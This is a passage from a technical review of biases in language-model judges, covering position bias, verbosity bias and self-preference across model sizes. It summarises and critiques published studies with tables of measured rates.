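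*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which shares its main title with the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, tested position bias with 50 pairs of identical answers. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was within 4 percentage points of its share for the second, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

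But the judges could declare a tie, which is the correct verdict when two texts are identical. Similar answers are a better test of position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges declared ties on identical answers but often changed their verdicts when similar answers swapped positions.

### Why repeatable verdicts can still be biased

An ordinary repeat test shows a judge the same pair of answers several times in the same order. A judge that always picks the first answer would get a perfect score on this test, even though swapping the answers would reverse every verdict.

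Qwen 3 8B is a milder case. On MT-Bench, its individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time, yet its verdict flipped on 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are 99.4% and 12.2%. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high repeat reliability and position bias the consistency-bias paradox, and advise developers to check for position bias before trusting a judge with high repeat reliability.

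Randomness can also cause flips unrelated to position. GPT-5.4-mini's runs matched its majority verdict only 94.3% of the time. With three runs per pair, this implies that two runs in the *same* order would disagree on about 11% of pairs, close to its flip rate of 13.7%. For Qwen 3 8B, the figure would be only about 1%.

This comparison is rough because the published flip rates may already average over several runs. Still, randomness could account for much of GPT-5.4-mini's flipping and almost none of Qwen 3 8B's. It would also explain why GPT-5.4-mini flips fairly often but has a net tilt toward either position that is close to zero.

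### A judge that nearly always picks the second answer

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows unremarkable position bias on MT-Bench, with a net tilt of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3%. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) got very different results when the model compared summaries of news articles. They gave it 1,000 pairs, each with two machine-written summaries of the same article, and showed every pair in both orders. The judge had to reply with a single letter, A or B for the better summary or C for a tie.

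With each pair shown in both orders, Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one. For GPT-4o-mini the counts were 273 and 27, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash they were 68 and 38.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues use these verdicts to estimate a bias β for each judge. Their model is close to the one in the opening section, but adds a term for ties. The log-odds of a judge choosing the answer shown first over the one shown second are 2(θ + β), where θ depends on the difference in quality between the answers.

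The estimates of β are −2.35 for Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When two summaries are equally good, θ is zero and the odds that the judge chooses the second over the first are exp(−2β), or about 110 to 1 for Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The model estimates the quality of each pair separately, so β is closer to a judge's underlying bias than a flip rate is. A more capable judge doesn't necessarily have a weaker bias. Haiku 4.5 is far better than GPT-4o-mini at recognising right answers on JudgeBench, yet its bias on these summaries is about four times as large. This comparison doesn't test the effect of size, since all three judges come from the smaller end of their makers' ranges.

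It isn't clear why Haiku 4.5 behaves so differently on the two tasks. The summaries may be closer in quality than the MT-Bench answers. The prompt also did not let the model reason before giving its letter, whereas Norman and colleagues recorded free-form reasoning with each verdict.

Even the direction of a judge's bias can change between studies. GPT-4o-mini preferred the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. A developer who wants to correct for a judge's bias therefore has to measure it on their own task and prompt instead of relying on published results.

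### Multiple-choice questions up to 1.6 trillion parameters

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, covering a wider range of sizes than any study of judges. The task differs from judging because the model picks one of four short options instead of comparing two full answers, but the study shows how position affects a choice as models grow.

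Li and colleagues used about 14,000 MMLU questions. They put the correct option in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and recorded the accuracy each time. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, first when the model answered directly and then when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Step by step |
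|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | 3.6 | 3.6 |

For direct answers, the table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model has the largest gap, but the 8-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 235-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-V4's gap is no smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model's.

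The trend is smoother when the models reason first. Step-by-step prompting cuts the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. For Qwen3-235B, the gap falls from 12.1 to 2.7. The gap doesn't change for GPT-5.2, however, and it grows for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Small changes to the prompt can matter more than size. Adding five worked examples without reasoning raised the gap to 56.9 points in the smallest model and from 1.6 to 10.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may have favoured certain option letters.

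The gap also depends on the language. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. If the same is true of judging, a judge that passes a position-bias test in English could still be badly biased in another language.

Two DeepSeek models were also tested in a mode that produces a much longer chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in this mode, while DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias without it. Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position bias, which is a strong claim to base on these results.

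### Whether reasoning helps judges too

Reasoning should reduce position bias most where it also improves accuracy, on questions with a right answer that the judge can work out.

The evidence from judging is mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without written reasoning. It measured how far each judgment moved when the answers swapped places, using both the average change and the average squared change, which gives large changes much more weight. For example, if ten judgments each move by one point, both averages are 1, but if one judgment moves by ten points and the other nine don't move, the average change is still 1 and the average squared change is 10.

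Leaving out the reasoning always lowered the squared measure, even where it raised the plain average. Judges that reasoned first therefore had more cases of extreme position bias, possibly because a judge's verdict strongly favors an answer once it has written an argument for it. The verdict then changes a lot when a different order leads to a different argument. When judges ranked a whole list of answers, however, asking for the ranking directly gave the most position bias, and including an intermediate step gave the least.

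Soumik's results are more favourable to reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged MT-Bench pairs in both orders with a minimal prompt, 32.8% of the final verdicts were ties, either because the model declared a tie or because its verdicts differed between the two orders. A prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria lowered this to 12.5%. Soumik attributes the drop to the model changing its verdict less often when the order was swapped. The criteria may have contributed as much as the reasoning.

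Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can all reason at length, would have net tilts below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. This result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers turned reasoning off in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and kept it to a minimum in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Swapping the order and what it costs

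The simplest remedy is to put the answers in random order and call the judge once per pair. This doesn't make any single verdict more reliable, but over many questions each model gains from the bias about as often as it loses. If a new model's answer were always shown first, a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time would make the new model seem to beat an equal rival by 60 to 40.

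Calling the judge twice, once in each order, also improves individual verdicts. If the judge gives scores or probabilities, the developer can average them over the two orders. In the simple model, averaging the log-odds removes the bias completely. If the judge gives only a letter, the developer can record a tie whenever the two calls pick different answers, as Zheng and colleagues do.

Soumik tested this tie rule on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose by 0.7 to 3 points for the other four judges, which could be chance. The rule lowered agreement on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Agreement there fell from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o, from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 66.5% to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, and by less for the other two judges.

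The losses occur because the rule records a tie whenever the judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers. Suppose a judge flips on 20 of 100 pairs and is right on 60 of the other 80. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it is also right on about 10 of the 20, for a total of about 70. Under the tie rule, all 20 become ties and count as wrong, because LLMBar's labels include no ties, so the total drops to 60. MT-Bench raters do declare ties, probably more often on the close pairs where judges flip, so the rule can gain as much there as it loses.

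Seeing both orders doesn't make the judge any worse at recognising the better answer, although Soumik advises against swapping on adversarial data. A developer who gave each answer half a win on flipped pairs would expect 70 points in the example, the same as with one random order. The developer could also send the flipped pairs to a stronger judge or a person.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and a small judge gives fewer consistent verdicts in return. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini gives the same verdict in both orders on only 62% of pairs, compared with 98% for Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency on similar answers from 65% to 77.5% by adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. The examples made each call about four times as expensive, and the researchers weren't sure that the more consistent verdicts were also more accurate.

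Swapping can't make a judge reliable if its verdicts depend almost entirely on position. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order on 908 of the 1,000 pairs of summaries, so the tie rule would leave at most 92 pairs for comparing the systems that wrote the summaries.

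## Verbosity bias: differences between model families more than between sizes

Many judges prefer the longer of two answers, but how strongly they prefer it has no clear relation to their size. Models from different companies can respond very differently to the same padding, and changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the judge. The effect of size on verbosity bias is less well established than its effect on position bias, on a judge's preference for its own answers, or on a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers.

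### Why a preference for length may be justified

A judge is biased if its verdict depends on the order of two answers, because swapping them doesn't change their quality. A preference for longer answers is harder to identify as bias, because a longer answer often contains more. It may include a useful example or a case that the shorter one leaves out. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to ignore length but also to weigh depth and level of detail, which usually take more words.

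People also tend to choose longer answers. On the Chatbot Arena votes that Salinas and colleagues used, always picking the longer reply matched the votes clearly more often than guessing did. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the developers of AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot ranking, did not correct for length at first because they had found similar biases in people.

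*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that splits an answer's win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that depends on how much information the answer carries. According to this analysis, longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But the paper also cites evidence that verbose answers are often less accurate than concise ones, and that models tend to write more when uncertain.

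A judge has a verbosity bias only if it prefers longer answers more than their content justifies. To measure this, researchers can lengthen an answer without adding content, or compare the judge's preference for length with people's on the same pairs. A third method correlates length with the judge's verdicts, without controlling for content or comparing the judge with people.

### The repetitive-list test

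Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten. The judge compared the new answer with the old one and failed if it called the new one better.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The simpler test with identical answers had not revealed this problem.

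The gap between GPT-4 and the other two is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was less biased toward long answers. An answer that gives the same list twice is worse than the original, so a judge can pass by noticing the repetition. In the tilt-and-sharpness model, a sharper judge would pass more often even with the same bias.

Jayarao and colleagues also had another model pad the rejected answer in RewardBench pairs with a verifiable answer. The consistency of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, presumably the share of verdicts that the padding left unchanged, was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it. Without reasoning, padding seems to reduce consistency more than the other manipulations they tried, but its average covers only two categories (trick instructions, and maths and coding). In those categories, swapping the order of the answers gives an average consistency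 of 75%, so position was about as much of a problem as length. They report no padding results for their two smaller judges.

### Five judges on the same padded answers

Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions and then pad the answers without adding facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. The padding was meant to leave quality unchanged, so a judge that ignored length should declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, and it runs from −1 to +1.

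The table gives this score under three prompts. The combined prompt uses the step-by-step reasoning, adds scores on five criteria, and applies the tie rule for swapped answers.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
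| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and Claude differ by 0.56, which is too much to be chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, because with 50 pairs the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.14. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer on only six more pairs than the longer one. Gemini Pro scored higher than Flash, but that could also be chance, and their order reverses under the combined prompt.

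Soumik concludes that verbosity bias varies by model family. The prompt also matters a good deal, since GPT-4o is neutral by default but clearly prefers longer answers when it has to reason first. All five judges prefer the longer answer under the combined prompt, whose criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning and may encourage judges to reward elaboration. Google is the only company with two models in the test. With only one Claude model and one GPT model, the test can't show whether a difference comes from the family or from that particular release.

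Answer order could have affected the minimal-prompt scores. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score +0.36. But the combined prompt removes this effect by using both orders, and Llama's score is even higher with that prompt.

Soumik also tested the judges on 25 long answers that had been cut to about 40% of their length. All five nearly always preferred the complete version, with accuracies from 88% to 100% under the minimal prompt. A judge biased toward length would also do well on this test, so we learn little about Llama or Gemini from it. It does show that Claude and GPT-4o are not biased against long answers as such.

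### Correlating length with the verdict

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges, including all five that Soumik tested. On MT-Bench pairs, they correlated the verdict with the length of answer A minus that of answer B. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They take this as a sign that verbosity has become a much smaller problem since 2023, but warn that they tested only one prompt.

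The correlations have no clear order by judge size. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B both have a correlation of 0.0011, while the larger Mixtral 8x22B has the second-highest, 0.0084. Within families, the larger judge has the lower correlation in four of five pairs from the same generation, but the biggest of these differences is 0.007, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.02 for a correlation based on 2,391 comparisons.

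The two measures rank the five judges that appear in both studies in nearly opposite orders. Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter answer in Soumik's test, has the highest correlation of the five (0.0035), and Llama and Gemini Flash have the lowest. The differences between these correlations are so small that they are probably noise. It is harder to explain why a judge with a score of +0.44 on padded answers has a correlation of 0.001 on ordinary ones.

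The explanation may be how Norman and colleagues coded lengths and verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders, and their definition doesn't specify what happens to the two numbers when the answers swap places. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and a pair has one answer of 300 words and one of 100. The table shows two ways to record its verdicts, with +1 for the answer shown first and −1 for the one shown second.

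| | Verdict | Length difference, updated after the swap | Length difference, not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer first | +1 | +200 | +200 |
| Short answer first | −1 | −200 | +200 |

If the length difference is updated, it always has the same sign as the verdict, and the correlation is strongly positive. If it isn't, every length difference appears once with +1 and once with −1, so the correlation is zero. The correlation is also zero if the program converts the verdicts back to the original order but still updates the length difference. With either mistake, the correlation would be zero for any judge whose verdicts don't depend on position, however strongly it preferred longer answers.

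The published values are suspiciously small, which fits this mistake. Even if length had no effect on the judges' verdicts, chance alone would typically put correctly calculated values around 0.02 from zero, yet all 21 are within 0.0103. This is less surprising than it would be for 21 separate samples, because the judges were given the same pairs and often agreed, but their verdicts differ enough that correctly calculated values would probably be more scattered. With the mistake, consistent verdicts cancel out, so only the roughly 10% of pairs on which a judge flips its verdict can affect the value. Chance would then produce values around 0.006 from zero, much closer to the published ones.

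There is also good reason to expect a positive correlation from an unbiased judge. If MT-Bench raters prefer longer answers, as Arena visitors do, a judge that agrees with them on about 80% of pairs should prefer longer answers too. This doesn't prove that Norman and colleagues made a coding mistake. They plan to release every verdict, which would allow others to check. Until then, their result is weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared, and the differences between their judges are not useful evidence about the effect of size.

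In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, and an earlier version of the analysis counted verdicts by position instead of by length. Soumik corrected the scores, but one of the paper's four main claims is still that all models score negative on the padded pairs.

### Comparing judges with people

Even with correct coding, a correlation between length and verdict doesn't show which wins were deserved. Human verdicts on the same pairs can help identify them.

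*AudioJudge* (2025) tested for verbosity bias in models that judge spoken chatbot replies. It selected pairs that people had rated as ties and in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. All the judges preferred the longer reply more often than chance would explain. They seem to favour length more than people do, although a tie is a coarse verdict and the longer reply may have been slightly better in some pairs. The judges' ranking of the chatbots still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the preference for length didn't favour particular chatbots.

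Soumik ran a similar check for formatting, but not for length. Two people compared 30 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. They preferred markdown in 57% of their verdicts, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97%. A length test would need the same check, because some readers may find an expanded answer clearer even if it adds no facts. Formatting can also distort measures of verbosity bias, since long answers often use more of it.

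### Removing length from a win rate

Dubois and colleagues tried to correct for length after the judge had compared the answers. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to the same 805 instructions, and a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo compares their answers. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. Developers could raise it just by asking for longer answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

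Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(prefers model m) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(ΔL / SD) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)

Here σ is the logistic curve from the opening section. The θ terms describe the general strength of model m and baseline b, and the last term allows for the difficulty of instruction x, since a model may be better at some tasks than others. In the middle term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and SD is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an extra hundred words matter less when the model's answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for model m.

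After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero for every instruction and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted win rate is 68%. Setting ΔL to zero lowers the predicted win rate to 50%.

After this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Some rankings changed a lot. The open model Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM had a raw win rate of 33.2%, about twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. With length controlled, the two scored 29.7% and 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had rewarded length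 more than Arena visitors did, although the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The correction estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long, which isn't always what a developer wants to know. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more, the correction may remove some of the credit they deserve. It can also create new ways to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the strongest ones that were about as long as the baseline's, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

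Researchers could help test the effect of judge size by fitting the same regression to the verdicts of judges of different sizes from one family and to human votes on the same pairs, then comparing the values of φ. Because φ is measured in log-odds, it should depend less on how often a judge is unsure than a simple count of longer answers chosen would. Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression to only one judge's verdicts.

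### What is known about size

There is little evidence on how size affects this bias within a model family. *REPA* (2025), which uses Russian answers labelled by type of error, includes two sizes of the GigaChat model as judges. GigaChat Lite chose the longer answer most often of all the judges, in up to 57% of pairs for one error type, while GigaChat Max consistently did so in less than 40%. This is consistent with larger judges having a weaker bias, but T-Lite-it-1.0, a small model from another company, chose the longer answer about as rarely as GigaChat Max. Measuring the bias would also require knowing how often the longer answer was better, since a judge that chooses it in 57% of pairs may be right to do so.

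Gemini Pro and Flash, the only other usable pair, show no reliable difference on padded answers. Zhou and colleagues found that larger generative judges were less easily misled, but their tests combined extra length with other misleading features, and they had trained the judges to resist those features.

Some researchers nevertheless assume that a judge's size affects its bias. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) presents a model that checks judges' verdicts for bias, and the model's prompt states that smaller judges are more likely to be biased. This statement is part of the checking model's instructions and isn't a measurement of verbosity bias.

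Training may explain why verbosity bias differs more between families than between sizes. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. If a company trains all its models on similar preference data, its small and large models could learn the same preference for length, while another company's data might teach its models to avoid padding. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, which would require researchers to train models of several sizes on the same preference data and have them judge the same padded answers.

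## Self-preference: why studies disagree about the effect of size

A judge shows self-preference when it chooses its own answer over another model's, whether or not its own is better. Some researchers find that this tendency grows with the judge's size and others that it shrinks, mainly because they measure different things. Larger judges choose their own answers more often, but those answers are usually better. When the judgments of a panel of other models are the reference, small judges overrate their own answers the most, largely because they judge poorly. The most careful comparison is between how a judge treats its own inferior answers and how it treats equally inferior answers by other models. By that measure, self-preference is much weaker than it first appears, but it still grows with size in several tests.

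### How often a judge chooses itself

The simplest measure is a plain count:

self-choice rate = (pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer) / (all pairs)

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested 11 open judges against seven other models. Judges that solved more of the tasks chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80 on maths (MATH500), 0.82 on factual questions (MMLU) and 0.77 on programming (MBPP+). On maths, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in 55% of comparisons and Qwen2.5 3B in 2%.

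The rise is weak evidence of bias, because a strong model's answers are usually better. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own maths answer 86% of the time against Mistral 7B but only 16% against GPT-4o, as expected of a judge that mostly follows quality. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, that answer was the right one in 97% of cases on maths, 84% on MMLU and 85% on programming. However, as with judging accuracy, a model that is nearly always right could score as high by always choosing its own answer.

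A low self-preference rate doesn't prove that a judge is fair either. Contradictory verdicts count as ties, so a judge that chooses mostly by position will hardly ever count as choosing its own answer. That may be why the 3B model's rate is so low.

### Excess over a panel of other judges

To take quality into account, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge with a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3:

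excess = w(judge) − w(panel)

Here w(judge) is the share of questions on which the judge prefers its own answer, and w(panel) is the share on which the panel prefers the judge's answer. If the judge prefers its own answer on 60 of 100 questions and the panel prefers it on 55, the excess is 5 percentage points.

By this measure, self-preference falls with size. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 70B on 500 AlpacaEval instructions. The excess was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 points for the 14B model. It was clearly lower in models above 7 billion parameters than in the rest.

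A weak judge can have a large excess without favouring itself. A 0.5B model rarely writes a better answer than Llama 3.1 70B. Suppose the panel prefers the small model's answer on 5 of 100 questions. If the small model judges by guessing, it will pick its own answer on about 50, which gives an excess of about 45 percentage points.

In the tilt-and-sharpness model, b now stands for the judge's tilt toward its own text. The derivation in *Beyond the Surface* assumes that the judge and panel are equally sharp, so any excess must come from b. But if the judge is less sharp than the panel and its answers are usually worse, the excess is positive even when b is zero. All the Qwen models faced the same strong opponent, so the smallest judges' answers compared worst. Those judges were also the least able to distinguish their answers from better ones.

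The same problem may explain a large gap between two models of equal size. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had an excess of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the instruction-tuned version. Chen, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning does not make self-preference worse, but the base model may just be a poorer judge.

The panel is also too imprecise to measure small biases. On 100 instructions, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The errors partly cancelled out, so the panel gave Llama 3.1 70B a 66% win rate against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 63% from the annotators. But with 26 disagreements in 100, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about 5 points. An error that large can't explain an excess of 41.7 points, but it could easily produce or hide one of 2.1.

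The results depend on which models are on the panel. With the full panel, the base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 8B had excesses of 0.4 and 21.6 points when each judged the other's answers against its own. When the researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 for another experiment, the excesses were 3.3 and 18.7, a shift of about 3 points from the 8B judge to the 70B judge. The total was 22.0 both times because any change in the panel's verdicts that raises one judge's excess lowers the other's by the same amount. The choice of panel therefore affects only how the total is divided between the two judges.

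### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Harmful self-preference is a judge's choosing its own answer when the other one is better. On questions with a known answer, researchers can measure it directly:

harmful rate = P(judge chooses its own answer, given that its own is wrong and the other is right)

The table gives the rates that Chen, Wei and colleagues report, averaged over the seven opponents.

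| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
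| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

The rate rises with size for Qwen2.5 on all three tests and for Llama on MMLU. Llama's rate on maths barely changes between 3 and 70 billion parameters, while Gemma's rises only on maths. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are wrong less often but show more harmful bias when they are wrong.

The 86% average for Qwen2.5 72B on maths is less reliable than it looks. The rate is 100% against five of the seven opponents, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. All seven count equally in the average, although a model this strong rarely loses to the weaker ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and lists only 20 usable cases for this judge on MATH500, compared with 71 for Qwen2.5 3B. Some of the 100% figures may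 therefore be based on one or two answers.

The published rates also don't fit the definition as written. When exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own over that of Phi-3.5, another small model, its answer was always right. The harmful rate for this opponent should therefore be zero, but the published figure is 100%. The most likely explanation is that the harmful rates were measured without ties, so the judge had to choose one of the two answers.

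How researchers treat ties can change the size trend. Roytburg and colleagues used the judge's average probability of choosing its own answer, which probably counts any probability of a tie as not choosing itself. They also appear to have pooled all cases instead of giving each opponent equal weight. Measured this way, the rate for Qwen2.5 rises only from 48% to 54% on maths and from 54% to 62% on MMLU as the model grows from 3 to 72 billion parameters. On programming, it falls from 50% to 26%, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues report a rise from 47% to 63%.

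A high harmful rate doesn't show that a judge favours answers because they are its own. A judge that works through the problem again may repeat its mistake and take the wrong answer for the right one. It would then prefer that answer whichever model wrote it. Measuring self-preference separately requires knowing how the judge treats other models' wrong answers.

### Comparing with equally inferior answers

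Roytburg and colleagues added this comparison. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than that of a reference model, and looked for other models whose answers to the same questions were also worse than the reference. The judge then compared each of these answers with the reference, just as it had compared its own:

corrected excess = average of [s(own inferior answer) − s(other model's inferior answer)]

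Here s is the probability that the judge chooses the given answer over the reference, averaged over both orders of presenting the two. If several other models also did worse on a question, Roytburg and colleagues average over them. A judge that chooses its own inferior answers 35% of the time and other models' inferior answers 30% of the time has a corrected excess of 5 percentage points.

They applied this method to the AlpacaEval answers released with *Beyond the Surface* and used the same three-model panel's verdicts to decide which answers were inferior. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with Llama 3.1 70B as the reference. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

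| Parameters | Chooses own inferior answer | Chooses other models' inferior answers | Corrected excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The uncorrected rate falls with size while the corrected excess rises. Both can happen because larger judges are better at rejecting inferior answers, but the improvement is smaller for answers they wrote themselves. The smallest judge chooses an inferior answer half the time, whoever wrote it, so it is probably guessing. The 32B judge chooses other models' inferior answers only about 10% of the time, but it chooses its own more than twice as often.

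These figures also explain the large excess of the 0.5B judge in *Beyond the Surface*. That judge overrates its own answers because it can't tell good answers from bad, and it overrates other models' answers just as much. Roytburg and colleagues cite *Beyond the Surface* among the studies that found more self-preference in larger models, but it found the opposite.

Self-preference itself seems to grow with judge size, whereas a larger judge can seem less prone to position bias merely because it is less often unsure. The gap between the two rates for the 32B judge corresponds to a bias of about 0.9 in log-odds toward its own answers. With the same bias, a judge that otherwise guessed would choose its own inferior answers about 71% of the time, but the 0.5B judge does so only 50% of the time. This calculation is rough because it uses average probabilities instead of those for each pair.

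### How good the match is

The corrected excess measures self-preference fairly only if the other models' answers are as bad as the judge's own. On AlpacaEval, we know only that both lost to the same reference. When Qwen2.5 32B loses to Llama 3.1 70B, its answer may be nearly as good as Llama's, while a weaker model's losing answer may be far worse. An accurate judge would then prefer its own answer because it is better. This would inflate the excess most in large judges, since their answers are better than most and they can detect the difference.

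To address the problem, Roytburg and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's win rate against the reference and the average win rate of the models matched to it. It was 0.85, so strong judges mostly get strong matches. They also repeated the analysis for MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ with two stricter rules. One kept only answers with the same error as the judge's, and the other kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

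| Judge | All matches | Same error | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −2.7 | −3.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

The standard errors are about 2 to 4 points. Of the 11 judges, only Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B have a positive excess under all three rules, and they are three of the four largest. That supports a real effect of size, or at least of capability. But when the judges are compared with the closest models, the excess is clearly smaller for the 32B judge, and only Qwen2.5 72B's excess is about two standard errors above zero. Some of the excess in large judges therefore probably comes from comparing them with weaker models.

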